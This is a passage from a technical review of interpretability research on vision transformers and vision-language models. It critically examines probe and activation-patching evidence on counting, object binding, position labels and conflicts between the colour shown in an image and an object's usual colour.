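An appendix tests the parts of the pipeline loss. For pairs, the disentanglement loss and the reward for attention between the objects of a pair together give 85.6 per cent accuracy, and removing either one from the full set brings accuracy back to chance. Removing the reward for attention within objects lowers accuracy by only a few points. This suggests that separating shape from colour in the perceptual stage matters more than the exact pattern of attention that separates them.

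The appendix also gives 91.4 per cent for all losses combined and 49.4 for the disentanglement loss alone, while the main table gives 94.1 and 54.4. If these are different runs of the same experiment, chance alone can shift the results by several points. That is too little to explain the jump from 50 to over 90 per cent, but it makes the small differences hard to interpret.

The improvement may instead come from the extra information in the disentanglement loss, which uses the correct shape and colour of every object. The ordinary task never provides these labels, and the network may benefit from learning them whether or not it stores shape and colour in separate coordinates. To rule this out, one could train probes that read both attributes from all the coordinates, but Lepori and colleagues don't report such a control. They also don't report interventions on the networks trained with the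 added losses, so we know that those networks answer better but not whether they compute the answer as intended.

### What small, separate objects leave out

The objects in these images are very easy to find because they sit on white backgrounds, never overlap, and cover at most four neighbouring patches. In a photograph, a network has to determine which patches belong to the same object before it can identify that object's shape. Three later studies examine this step, but none repeats the swaps of shape and colour.

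In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to judge whether two patches of a photograph belong to the same object. Always answering "different" would be correct 72.6 per cent of the time. The best probe reached 90.2 per cent accuracy on the large version of DINOv2, 84.2 on a network trained with ImageNet labels, 82.9 on CLIP and only 76.3 on MAE.

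These results bear on why some networks have two stages and others don't. Lepori and colleagues suspect the amount of pretraining data, because CLIP and DINOv2 saw by far the most images. Li and colleagues credit the training objective. In their data, a network trained on ImageNet labels did slightly better than CLIP, which the number of images alone can't easily explain. But the two studies measure different things, and neither varies the amount of data while keeping the objective fixed. In the same-different study, the networks with the least data also had different objectives from the rest, except that DINO's objective is closely related to DINOv2's. That pair favours the data explanation, though DINOv2 differs from DINO in more than the number of images.

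MAE has the weakest signal for which patches belong together, yet after training it got 98.0 per cent of the discrimination images right. A network apparently doesn't need that signal for these toy images, because the objects are so small and far apart.

Networks use continuous outlines as one cue to group patches. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, trained probes on images of two identical blobs, then tested them on images with rotated or rearranged patches. The probes did better on the intact blobs but stayed well above chance on the scrambled ones. Certain attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, attend more strongly to a neighbouring patch when the outline continues into it. Replacing the output of the five most sensitive heads with its average often lowered probe accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. This identifies a specific function of the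 perceptual stage that the earlier images hardly required. But the experiment measured probe accuracy, so it doesn't show that the networks' own answers depend on these heads.

The grouping signal may also be unreliable for larger objects. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) reports that a probe becomes less likely to group two patches of the same object as the distance between them grows, though the probability levels off above zero. The signal's range doesn't grow with the object. Four neighbouring patches are the easiest case, so we can't assume that a colour swap would work as well on a bus that fills half the picture, where distant patches may not carry the same information about the whole object.

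### Shape, colour and relations in vision-language models

Some of the findings have counterparts in models that answer written questions about images. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, looked for shape and colour directions in Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL3. Their direction for "red" is the average state of red objects minus the average state of all objects, measured without any text. Putting the instruction "Focus on the shape of each object" before the image strengthened the direction for each object's own shape much more than the direction for its colour, and an instruction about colour did the reverse. Removing this change made the models less confident in their answers. Shape and colour are therefore separable enough in these models for an instruction to strengthen mainly one of them, at least for drawn objects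 that again fit the patch grid.

The two stages have a looser counterpart in *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed models two sample images that shared a pattern, such as small-large-small, and an invented name for it. The models then had to choose which of two further images had the same name. One repeated the pattern with new objects, and the other reused the old objects but broke the pattern.

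The researchers compared the models' internal states for the four images. In two Qwen3.5 models, the states for the samples were more similar to those for the candidate with the same objects in early layers, and to those for the candidate with the same pattern in later layers. In the smallest Qwen3.5 model, which chose at random, the candidate with the same objects stayed more similar in every layer. The shift from objects to pattern in the first two models resembles the order that Lepori and colleagues found, but it concerns similarity between whole images rather than attention between objects within one image.

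Minegishi and colleagues also patched individual attention heads in Gemma-4-26B. They ran the model on the same question with the two candidates in opposite positions, and moved one head's output between the runs at the point where the model gives its answer. A few heads had most of the effect, and the head that most strongly supported the pattern was near the end of the network. But the right letter also differs between the two runs, so a head that only passes on the chosen letter would have the same effect as one that represents the pattern. Patching between two questions with different patterns but the same right letter would help distinguish these possibilities.

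In a test with 60 judgements, the model chose the matching pattern 100 per cent of the time, but only 50 per cent, which is chance, after the three strongest of these heads were set to zero. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning first, with the same heads still set to zero, it chose the matching pattern every time. The heads are therefore necessary for a direct answer but not for an answer after written reasoning. The study does not show how the model finds the pattern in that case.

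## Is a concept used at the place where it can be read?

In the CLIP network that compared pairs of objects, the verdict "same" stayed readable in the object tokens after layer 5, but changing it there worked much less often. Huang and Chang studied this mismatch directly by using both probes and activation patching on the tokens of a vision transformer that counts objects.

### The simplest model of counting

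The network is a ViT-B/32 that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. It has 12 layers (numbered 0 to 11) and patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Huang and Chang drew 1,000 images containing 1 to 10 objects, with 100 images for each count, and trained the network on three quarters of them. The objects are black squares that fill one patch and black rectangles that fill three. After 225 passes through the training images, the network counted the objects correctly in every training and test image.

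The main patching experiments used an image of a square and a rectangle, and the same image without the rectangle. The researchers moved tokens between the two at each layer and recorded the network's score for "2" minus its score for "1".

They don't state a high-level model. The obvious one decides for each location whether an object is there, then adds up:

O_i = 1 if there is an object at location i, and 0 otherwise

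count = Σ O_i, summed over all locations

We align each O_i with the tokens at that location, and the count with the CLS token. A rectangle fills three patches but counts as one object, so "location" here means the place of a whole object. The model does not specify how the network groups the patches. We derived the predictions in the table from this model ourselves.

| Tokens moved | Source image | Base image | Prediction | Result |
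|---|---|---|---|---|
| rectangle | two objects | one object | 1 becomes 2 | as predicted, in early layers only |
| empty patches where the rectangle would be | one object | two objects | 2 becomes 1 | as predicted, in early layers only |
| square | two objects | one object | stays 1 | becomes 2 in middle layers |
| square | one object | two objects | stays 2 | becomes 1 in middle layers |
| CLS | two objects | one object | becomes 2 once CLS holds the count | becomes 2 in the final layers only |
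| CLS | one object | two objects | becomes 1 once CLS holds the count | becomes 1 in the final layers only |

The model succeeds at layers where almost any accurate network would. In the first layers, a token contains little beyond its own patch, so replacing it is close to editing the picture, as in the pointer puzzle. After the last layer, the classifier uses only the CLS token, so replacing that token must replace the answer. The model fails in the middle layers, which are a harder test. The square appears in both images, so its variable is 1 in both, and replacing its token with the one from the source image should change nothing, but the answer changes to the source image's count.

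This failure refutes one alignment, but not necessarily the whole model. Adding up locations may still describe the network if we match the locations with tokens in the first layers and the count with the final CLS token. But this alignment leaves out most of the computation. In the middle layers, moving the rectangle's own tokens no longer changes the answer, and moving the CLS token doesn't change it yet. The information that there is a rectangle must be elsewhere, and the swaps of the square show that at least some of it is in the square's token. Attention could have put it there in any of the earlier layers.

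Huang and Chang report that the pattern held across 20 pairs of images with different counts, but they give no success rates. Even if it held for every pair, a pattern that fails for one pair in seven would still hold for 20 pairs in a row about one time in twenty. All the results also come from one trained network, and another training run might produce a network that counts differently.

### How much of the count moves with a token?

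The square's token doesn't hold the full count. If it did, moving it would always give the source image's count, but the cases with three and four objects show that it doesn't. In the table, where R is the rectangle and S is a square, the sources are R + 2S and R + 3S.

| Source count | Objects in base image | Tokens moved | Prediction from adding locations | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
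| 3 | R | R | 1 | 2 at layers 7–8, never 3 |
| 3 | R | R and one S | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | two S | both S | 2 | 3 at layers 6–9 |
| 4 | R | R | 1 | 2 at layers 6–8 |
| 4 | R | R and one S | 2 | 3 at layers 6–7, 2 at layer 8 |
| 4 | R | R and any two S | 3 | never 4 |

The rectangle's state raises the answer from 1 to 2 whether it comes from an image with three objects or four, so it transfers some information about the other objects but not their exact number.

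One possible revision is that each object's tokens hold a partial total, and later layers add these up. The three-object case rules out the simplest version. At layers 7 and 8, the rectangle's state by itself gives an answer of 2, so its partial total must be at least 1.5 if the network rounds to the nearest whole number. The two squares' states give 3, so their partial totals must add up to at least 2.5. The sum for the original image would then be at least 4, but the network correctly answers 3. The revision could still hold if background tokens also contribute, or if later layers combine the totals differently.

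Alternatively, the network may write copies of the whole count to several places and average them. Attention could do this, since it takes weighted averages. Suppose the rectangle's copy has 40 per cent of the weight. Moving it from the three-object image gives 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, and moving it from the four-object image gives 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. Both round to 2, as observed. Combined weights of 65 per cent for any two objects' copies and 80 per cent for three reproduce the other rows.

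We chose those weights to fit the results, so the match is weak evidence. In the original pair of images, the square's token needs more than half of the weight to turn a 2 into a 1, which is awkward because the rectangle next to it fills three tokens.

In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) found evidence for both ideas in a larger model, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. They used drawings of up to nine shapes, copied the internal state of part of an image into a simple prompt that asks for a count, and recorded which number the model gave. With images of 10 by 10 patches, background states produced the right total with an average probability of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for object states. With images of 3 by 3 patches, which have little free space, object states did slightly better. The total therefore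 seems to be present in several places, including the background.

The states of individual objects produced something like a running count. In images with five objects, the third object's state gave "3" with probability 0.71 and the fifth gave "5" with probability 0.76. The fourth, however, gave "5" more often than "4". When Hasani and colleagues moved the last object's state between images, the answer tended to be the largest number held anywhere in the resulting image.

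This "largest number" rule can explain the counting network's three-object case if the rectangle holds 2, one square holds 3, and the other square was the one moved with the rectangle. In the four-object case, the rectangle again gives 2, so one of the squares would have to hold 4. Two of the three possible pairs of squares include that square, so moving either of these pairs with the rectangle should give 4, which never happened. The rule may depend on the language part of Qwen2.5-VL, which, unlike a plain vision transformer, reads image tokens in a fixed order.

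Moving tokens between images with equal counts would test whether a token holds a copy of the count or a partial total. Suppose two images each have four objects and share one square, but the other three objects are on the left in one image and on the right in the other. If the square's token holds a copy of the count, it holds 4 in both images, and moving it should not change the answer. If it holds a partial total, such as the number of objects to its left, moving it should change the answer for at least some arrangements. Pairs with unequal counts, tested at the same layer, would confirm that the swap can have an effect. A further test would move only background tokens, which should affect the answer if they hold copies. Huang and Chang don't report either test.

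### Readable too early and too late

For the probes, Huang and Chang took one random object token, one random background token and the CLS token from each image. At each layer, they trained a separate linear probe on each kind of token to predict the total count, and tested it on held-out images.

| Layers | Count in object tokens | Effect of moving object tokens | Count in CLS token | Effect of moving CLS token |
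|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | hard to read | only if this adds or removes an object | hard to read | none |
| middle | increasingly readable | even if the object is in both images | above 90 per cent | none |
| final | above 90 per cent | none | readable | changes the answer |

A researcher with only the probe results might misjudge what controls the output, concluding both that the CLS token holds the answer by the middle layers and that the object tokens matter most in the final layers.

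At the end of the network, object tokens can't affect the answer, because no later layer reads them. But in the four-object case, the effect had already disappeared at layer 9, where attention could still have passed the information on. The network's design therefore doesn't fully explain why these tokens have no effect.

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still adding information to the CLS token in the middle layers. A count inserted at layer 7 is therefore only part of the token's final state, and the information that later layers add from the base image's objects can outweigh it.

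A swap with no effect can also mean that the network has a backup. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* points out that such tests miss causes when several are each sufficient for the same result. If the CLS token and the object tokens can each produce the answer "2" alone, swapping only one of them doesn't change the answer, because the other still produces it.

Huang and Chang moved the CLS token in both directions, which rules out the simplest backups. If a "2" in either place were enough, moving the CLS token from the two-object image into the one-object image should have changed the answer to 2. If both places had to hold "2", the opposite swap should have changed the answer to 1. Neither happened in the middle layers. When the object tokens and the CLS token conflict at that stage, the object tokens may determine the answer, or the answer may match whichever number is stored in more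 copies.

The low probe scores for object tokens in the middle layers are harder to interpret. They seem to count against the idea that each token holds a copy of the total, but the probes may have missed a pattern that more examples would have revealed. With one token per image, each probe had only about 750 training examples, and a linear classifier on 768 numbers can fit almost any labelling of so few points. Each probe also had to use the same weights for squares and rectangles, whose tokens may store the count differently. The tokens could also hold a readable partial total that a probe trained to find the full total would miss.

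### Counting tests that remove objects or move whole images

The idea of adding up locations looks much better if we only remove objects. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to count black stones on a Go board. Its image encoder has two transformer layers, and each stone fits one patch. When they blocked attention to the tokens of up to three stones, the model's answer fell by exactly the number of stones blocked in almost every case. With five stones, this happened in either 73 or 77 per cent of cases, as the paper gives different figures in different places.

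This test resembles removing the rectangle from the two-object image, a test that the location model also passed in Huang and Chang's early layers. It can't detect whether a stone's token holds information about other stones. To detect that, the researchers would have to move a stone's token between two boards that both contain the stone but have different totals.

The same study found a large gap between what a probe can read and what the model answers. The model had learned to count up to 49 stones in images and up to 99 characters in text. On boards with 50 to 99 stones it never gave the right number, although a probe on the image encoder still identified every stone. The probe reads only whether a given position has a stone, and Pang and colleagues add up the results themselves. Its success therefore shows that the model has the information needed to count, but not that it has computed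 the total. Another task, in which the model judged whether a board and a text contained equal numbers, gives better evidence for a total. The model was right more than 70 per cent of the time on these larger boards, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Larger models also seem to transfer the count from one place to another. *Getting to the Point* (2026) replaced all the image tokens in fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL with those from an image with a different count. In the last layers, the model almost always kept its original answer, because the text tokens already held the information it needed. This matches the final layers of the counting network, with the text tokens corresponding to the CLS token.

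The result can depend on how many tokens we replace at once. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine vision-language models on images that conflict with what the models expect. Replacing the state at a single token position didn't change the models' answers, but replacing the whole sequence did. Replacing only the image tokens produced 97 to 101 per cent of the full effect in the LLaVA models and DeepSeek-Janus, and 70 per cent in Qwen2-VL. Replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2 per cent of answers. So even when replacing a single token has no effect, the model may still be using information spread across many tokens.

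### Interventions that measure only the probe

Some studies intervene on a network but measure the effect with a probe instead of the network's own output. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) trained linear probes on a ViT-B/16 image classifier to predict each patch's depth, or distance from the camera. The best probes had an average error of about 0.88 metres. Sanghavi then removed the direction each probe reads, which raised the probe's error by 49 to 165 per cent. Removing random directions usually changed the error very little.

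This result follows almost entirely from the definition of a linear probe. The probe multiplies a token's state h by its weights w and adds a constant b:

predicted depth = w · h + b

Once we remove the direction w from h, the first term is zero, so the probe predicts b for every patch. Its error then depends only on how far b is from the true depths. Sanghavi takes the small increase in error at layer 6 as a sign that depth is spread over several directions there, but a different b could produce the same increase. Removing a random direction has little effect because, in 768 dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to w.

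Removing one direction does not necessarily remove the concept, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports for networks that process sequences of symbols. A new probe trained after the removal would show how much information about the concept remains.

Sanghavi's patching experiment is more informative. For 20 pairs of images, Sanghavi replaced only the depth component at one layer and read the depth again at later layers. In middle layers, 76 per cent of the change remained one layer later, while changes made in early layers almost disappeared within two layers. Later representations of depth therefore depend partly on earlier ones. But the network's task is to classify images, and the experiment doesn't measure whether its classifications changed.

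Li and colleagues come closer to measuring use in their study of whether two patches belong to the same object. They took the part of each patch's state that carries this grouping signal and shuffled it between patches at layer 18 of DINOv2. Accuracy at outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent. However, they retrained the component that draws the outlines, so this score, like a probe's, mainly shows what a newly trained component can recover from the patches' states.

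The shuffling also raised the DINO training loss from 0.618 to 0.675. This is better evidence of use, because the loss depends on what the network's later layers do with the altered states. Shuffling an unrelated subspace of the same size would show how much of the increase comes from disturbing the network at all, rather than from disrupting the grouping signal. Li and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the signal improves performance on other tasks, and *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* still lists a causal account as the clearest next step.

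## How do vision-language models keep features attached to the right object?

A model can count objects without knowing which colour goes with which shape, but it needs to know this to describe them. Given an image of a red square and a blue circle, a model could correctly detect red, blue, square and circle and still describe a blue square and a red circle, because both scenes contain the same four features. Researchers call the task of keeping each feature with its own object the binding problem.

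In the same-different experiments, CLIP's tokens for an object carried both its shape and its colour, so an image encoder can keep the two together, at least for small, separate objects. A vision-language model must also connect these features with words. If a question asks for the colour of "the square", the model has to take it from the square's patches, not the circle's.

### How image tokens reach the language model

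A vision-language model has a vision encoder, an adapter and a language model. The encoder turns the image into patch tokens, and the adapter converts each one into a vector of the length the language model uses. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of passing these vectors to the language model. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3 add them to the prompt as extra tokens alongside the words. LLaMA-3.2 keeps them outside the prompt, and the text tokens attend to them through additional attention layers.

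The language model then writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each from the final state of the last token in the sequence. Information from the image must therefore reach that token to affect the answer.

Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys, and copies more of the value from tokens whose keys match better. A model could therefore mark an object's position in the keys, which determine which patches a head reads, and carry the object's colour in the values that the head copies.

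### Position labels as pointers

Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, propose that vision-language models give each object a position ID, a vector that marks where the object is without describing it, and can use this vector as a pointer to fetch the object's features. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) had proposed a similar step for text, in which attention heads use an abstract variable to retrieve the word it stands for.

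In their main task, the prompt describes all the objects in an image except one, and the model has to describe the missing one. For example, an image shows an orange triangle on the left and a purple triangle on the right. The prompt is "There is an orange triangle and a", and the right answer begins with "purple". We can write the hypothesis as a high-level model:

P = position of the object that the prompt describes

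T = position of the object that the prompt leaves out

answer = colour of the object at T

With two objects, T is the position that isn't P. Assouel and colleagues expect a different set of attention heads to handle each line, with ID retrieval heads finding P, ID selection heads working out T, and feature retrieval heads fetching the colour.

### Image pairs that separate position from colour

The researchers find these heads by swapping the output of one head at a time between two images while keeping the prompt the same. The table uses the two triangles as the base image.

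| Variable | Source image | Token at which the swap happens | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | the same triangles with their places exchanged | words for the orange triangle | orange |
| T | the same triangles with their places exchanged | last token | orange |
| colour at T | a pink triangle instead of the purple one | last token | pink |

The swap of T distinguishes heads that carry the missing object's position from heads that carry its colour. The right answer is "purple" for both images, so a head that carries colour would bring in "purple" and change nothing. A head that carries position would bring in "left", and the model would answer "orange" because the base image has the orange triangle on the left. That answer is wrong for both images, and only a head that carries position should produce it.

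The colour swap is less specific because the source image's own answer is "pink", so the swap would also succeed with a head that only passes on a finished answer.

Assouel and colleagues measure each swap with a causal mediation score. Let a be the base image's right answer and a* the answer predicted after the swap. Write z for the model's scores for possible next tokens before the swap, and z′ for its scores afterwards. The mediation score is:

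s = [z′(a*) − z′(a)] − [z(a*) − z(a)]

Suppose "purple" scores 12 and "orange" 9 before the swap, and they score 11 and 10.5 afterwards. Then s = (10.5 − 11) − (9 − 12) = 2.5. The swap strongly shifts the scores towards "orange", but the model still answers "purple". Interchange intervention accuracy would count this as a failure, whereas the mediation score counts it as a large effect. The mediation score is therefore useful for finding heads that each contribute a little, but it can be positive even when the high-level model predicts the wrong output.

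The effects of single heads are often small. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the highest scores are about 0.2 for ID retrieval, 0.5 for ID selection and 2 for feature retrieval. The scores are logarithmic, so a score of 0.2 raises the odds of "orange" against "purple" by about 22 per cent, while a score of 2 multiplies the odds of "pink" by about seven.

The researchers averaged the scores over 50 samples for each kind of swap in seven models: Qwen2-VL, three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-OneVision. In Qwen2-VL, the ID retrieval heads are mostly in layers 12 to 16, the ID selection heads in layers 18 and 19, and the feature retrieval heads in layers 20 to 27. The hypothesis requires this order, and the similarities between internal states also follow it. At the last token, states in layers 18 to 21 resemble each other most when the missing objects have similar positions, and states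 in layers 23 to 26 resemble each other most when the objects have similar features.

### Moving the labels on the image patches

An earlier version of the study, by Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), has the clearest test of whether the labels are separate from the features. It covered only Qwen2-VL. Each image had four objects with different shapes and colours, and the prompt asked for the colour of one shape. The researchers calculated the average difference D between the keys of patches at two positions, A and B, and used it to exchange the labels:

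new key at A = key at A + D

new key at B = key at B − D

When the researchers changed the keys in layers 21 to 28, where they had found feature retrieval heads, the model answered questions about the object at A with the colour of the object at B in 93 to 99 per cent of cases. Changing the keys only in earlier layers worked far less well.

The swap did not change the values, so the colours stayed in their original patches. D is also an average over many images, so it should carry little information about any particular object. A model that matched only shapes and colours should not respond this way.

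In another test, Assouel and colleagues examined whether the label depends on an object's place in the picture or its place within the group of objects. They kept one object in the centre of a three-by-three grid and placed the other three around it in different arrangements. In the Qwen models, the label depended more on the object's place within the group, such as "lower right", than on its place in the picture. This tendency was weaker in the LLaVA models.

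They also edited the labels in computer-rendered scenes of two coloured animals, such as a red dolphin on a beach, by subtracting the average vector for one side and adding the average vector for the other. With the best settings, this worked in more than 79 per cent of cases for every model and every set of heads. However, they chose the number of heads and the edit strength based on results from this same task and don't describe a separate test set, so the figure may be somewhat too high.

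A test on real photographs from the COCO collection is harder to interpret. Nobody knows which labels a model gives to the objects in a photograph, so the researchers assumed that the labels follow the order in which the model lists the objects. They took the average output of the ID selection heads at the first item of a list and inserted it at the second, expecting the model to repeat the first object. But a vector meaning "first item in the list" could have this effect without marking a position in the image.

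### Which variables did the interventions test?

The swaps and edits acted on P, T, the colour at T and the labels attached to the patches, but the connections between these variables are mostly inferred. Changing P at the words of the prompt shifts the answer as predicted, and the heads for T come a few layers later. This suggests that the model computes T from P, but P could also affect the answer by another route. We could test this by changing P while holding the ID selection heads at their original values. If the high-level model is right, the answer should stay "purple". Assouel and colleagues don't report this test.

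We also don't know how all the patches of an object come to have the same label, or how the model selects T when several objects are missing from the prompt. In a regular two-by-two grid, Qwen2-VL always listed the four objects in reading order. The model may therefore select the next object with an ordering rule, a rule it doesn't need when there are only two objects.

Some evidence that such heads are necessary comes from disabling them. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) reports on a task in which models draw a box around the object that a text describes. With a small set of heads disabled, the models still formatted their answers correctly but drew the boxes in the wrong places.

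Assouel and colleagues ran a similar experiment on counting in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Accuracy fell to 0 per cent when they set the 250 highest-scoring of the model's 2,560 heads to zero, but stayed near 70 per cent when they did the same to the 500 lowest-scoring heads. The loss of accuracy may partly reflect general damage to the model, because high-scoring heads may be important for many tasks and the prompt required a numbered list and a fixed answer format.

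### Do weak labels cause binding errors?

Models make more binding errors when objects share features. If an image contains a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle, neither "red" nor "square" picks out a single object. Assouel and colleagues found that the position labels were also less distinct in such images, both at the prompt words and at the last token.

To test whether the weak labels cause the errors, they replaced the outputs of the ID selection heads with averages from images whose objects had distinct features. The table gives accuracy in per cent. We calculated the last column.

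| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared features with replaced labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3 | 27.5 | 32.1 | 11 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2 | 69.0 | 80.1 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 29 |

The replacement label marks the missing object's true position, so the researchers are giving the model the location of the answer. Accuracy would rise even if the model had first gone wrong much earlier, for instance by matching "red square" with the wrong patches. The experiment shows that later layers can often retrieve the right features once they have the correct label. It therefore places some of the errors at or before the ID selection heads, but doesn't show where they begin. Inserting the same labels for images with distinct features would show how much of the gain comes from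 supplying the location.

An independent blog post, *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"*, gives reasons for caution. It mostly found the same order of heads, but in three of the models different kinds of heads were mixed together. Editing patch keys worked less well than in the original study, and removing high-scoring heads had a similar effect on counting to removing low-scoring ones. With nine objects that shared features, replacing Qwen2.5-VL-3B's labels lowered its accuracy from 92.9 to 92.6 per cent. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the replacement raised accuracy from 70.5 to 78.2 per cent.

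Most of these attempts identified the heads using only one sample per kind of swap, compared with 50 in the original, so they may have selected worse heads. But using more samples didn't help with LLaVA-1.5-7B. The author also suspects differences in prompts and in how the code decides which patches belong to an object. For now, the evidence for position labels is stronger for the Qwen models than for the LLaVA models.

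### Does the vision encoder lose the information?

A label could be weak because the vision encoder never separated the objects properly. Tartaglini and colleagues looked for the source of such errors by asking three vision-language models about scatter plots. Each dot had its own combination of shape and colour, so a question such as "What is the (x, y) coordinate of the red triangle?" required the model to attach a position to the right dot. The models also had to count the dots, find the highest or lowest one, and calculate distances and averages. Counting accuracy fell from 100 per cent with one dot to 0 with sixteen in all three models.

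The researchers first swapped states inside the vision encoder, using pairs of plots that differed as little as possible. They moved the tokens at the dots' locations from the source plot to the target plot and checked whether the model gave the answer for the source plot. It always did when the swap was at the start of the encoder, where swapping tokens amounts to editing the image. In deeper layers, swapping only the dots' tokens became less effective, while swapping all the other tokens became more effective or stayed about the same. Swapping the whole layer always worked better than swapping either group alone.

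Information about the dots therefore spreads to other tokens inside the encoder, as it did in the counting network. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the two groups of tokens work together. The two groups may instead hold copies of the same information, in which case the copies left in place can keep the answer from changing.

For the second step, they trained linear probes to read each dot's coordinates and tested them on combinations of x and y that weren't in the training data. The probes were 100 per cent accurate in all three vision encoders but less accurate in the language models. Accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision and stayed fairly high in InternVL3, which was also the best of the three at reporting coordinates. In LLaMA-3.2, accuracy jumped after the first layer that reads the image but never reached the encoder's level.

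Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the handoff between the vision encoder and the language model. Giving LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision the true coordinates as text improved their answers substantially, which shows that bad coordinates cause many of the errors. But the probes can't show where the coordinates go wrong. The encoder may represent them in a form that a probe can read but the language model can't use well, or the language model may hold them in a form that a linear probe misses. The causal tests covered only the encoder, so a swap on either side of the handoff would be useful.

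Where binding happens may also depend on training. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* describes a vision transformer that receives the question together with the image. Its middle layers already separate scenes that contain the queried object from scenes that don't. Ordinary vision encoders process the image without the question, so they can't single out that object in advance.

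The handoff problem isn't universal either. GPT-5 scored 100 per cent on the coordinate questions and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6, compared with 41.9 for LLaVA-OneVision. We don't know whether GPT-5 and Gemini use position labels, because their developers don't publish the weights that researchers would need to swap internal states.

### When the image contradicts what the model knows

A feature can also come from the wrong source. If a model is shown a blue banana and answers "yellow", it has given this banana the usual colour of bananas. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* examined such cases in ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours.

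The models' internal states distinguished the blue banana from a yellow one about as well when the models answered wrongly as when they answered correctly. Probes also read the colour early in the network with similar accuracy in both cases. The researchers conclude that the models see the colour but sometimes fail to use it. This suggests that the problem arises after encoding, though the same uncertainty about probes applies here as for the scatter plots.

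In the swaps from *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* mentioned earlier, the base was the blue banana and the source was a yellow one. Both came with the same question, and the test used 100 pictures for each model. Replacing only the last token's state left 90 to 98 per cent of outputs unchanged, and switched the answer from the altered colour to the usual one in at most 1 per cent of cases. Replacing the states of the whole sequence switched the answer this way in 60 to 84 per cent of cases.

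Later layers receive the image only through these states, so replacing the whole sequence at any layer should reproduce the yellow banana's run from that layer on. That result therefore doesn't show where the model resolves the conflict. Replacing only the image tokens is more informative. It had nearly the same effect in most models, so the image tokens at that depth still hold the colour that later layers will use.

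In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) changed the question instead of the image. They showed five models a blue strawberry and asked either what colour it was in the picture or what colour strawberries usually are. Here the common error went the other way, as models asked about the usual colour mostly reported the colour in the picture. They gave the usual colour in only 17.7 to 55.7 per cent of cases.

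Lietzow and colleagues then took examples that a model answered correctly under both questions, and swapped states at the last token between the two runs. They measured the effect with a restoration score:

R = (Δ_patched − Δ_base) ÷ (Δ_source − Δ_base)

Δ is the model's score for the usual colour minus its score for the colour in the picture. The numerator of R is a mediation score, with its sign reversed in one of the two directions, and the denominator is the full difference between the runs. R is therefore 1 if the swap reproduces that difference completely and 0 if the swap has no effect.

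In this experiment, swaps at the last token worked. Only 2.5 to 4.8 per cent of attention heads, mostly in the second half of the network, had a strong effect. Setting these heads to zero changed 68 to 96 per cent of correct answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture. It changed only 0.8 to 7.5 per cent of correct answers about the picture, so the effect wasn't just general damage. The models seem to answer with the colour in the picture unless these heads bring in the object's usual colour.

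### The right place depends on the variable

These results seem to conflict about the last token. Replacing it had almost no effect in the blue banana example, but swapping attention heads there worked for position labels and for the two strawberry questions.

The position-label model suggests an explanation. In Qwen2-VL, the last token holds the position of the relevant object around layers 18 and 19, and only later gets the colour from the image tokens. The banana study chose its layers by finding where the picture's colour overtakes the usual colour in the model's scores, around layer 20 in Qwen2-VL. If the last token holds mainly a position at that depth, replacing it changes little, because both pictures have a banana in the same place. Later layers then read "blue" from the unchanged image tokens. This is our interpretation, and none of these studies tests it.

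The strawberry experiment changes a different variable: whether the question asks about the picture or about strawberries in general. This variable comes from the text, so it makes sense that the last token carries it. However, a late head might instead carry the finished answer, "red" or "blue". Both runs use the same image, so the swap alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Taking the state from a question about what colour bananas usually are would help tell them apart. The answer about the strawberry should become "red" if the head carries the type of question, and "yellow" if it carries the finished answer.

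| Study | What differs between the two runs | Where the researchers swapped states | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assouel and colleagues | places of two objects | ID selection heads, last token | shifts the answer towards the other object |
| Tartaglini and colleagues | dots in a scatter plot | dots' tokens in the vision encoder | strong in early layers, weaker later |
| *Arbitration Failure* | colour of an object | last token | almost none |
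| *Arbitration Failure* | colour of an object | all image tokens | usually changes the answer |
| Lietzow and colleagues | the question | a few heads, last token | shifts the answer towards the other colour |

A failed swap at a single token is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a variable. We first need to know which tokens could hold the variable at that depth, and whether later layers can still read the old value elsewhere. Testing several layers matters for the same reason.

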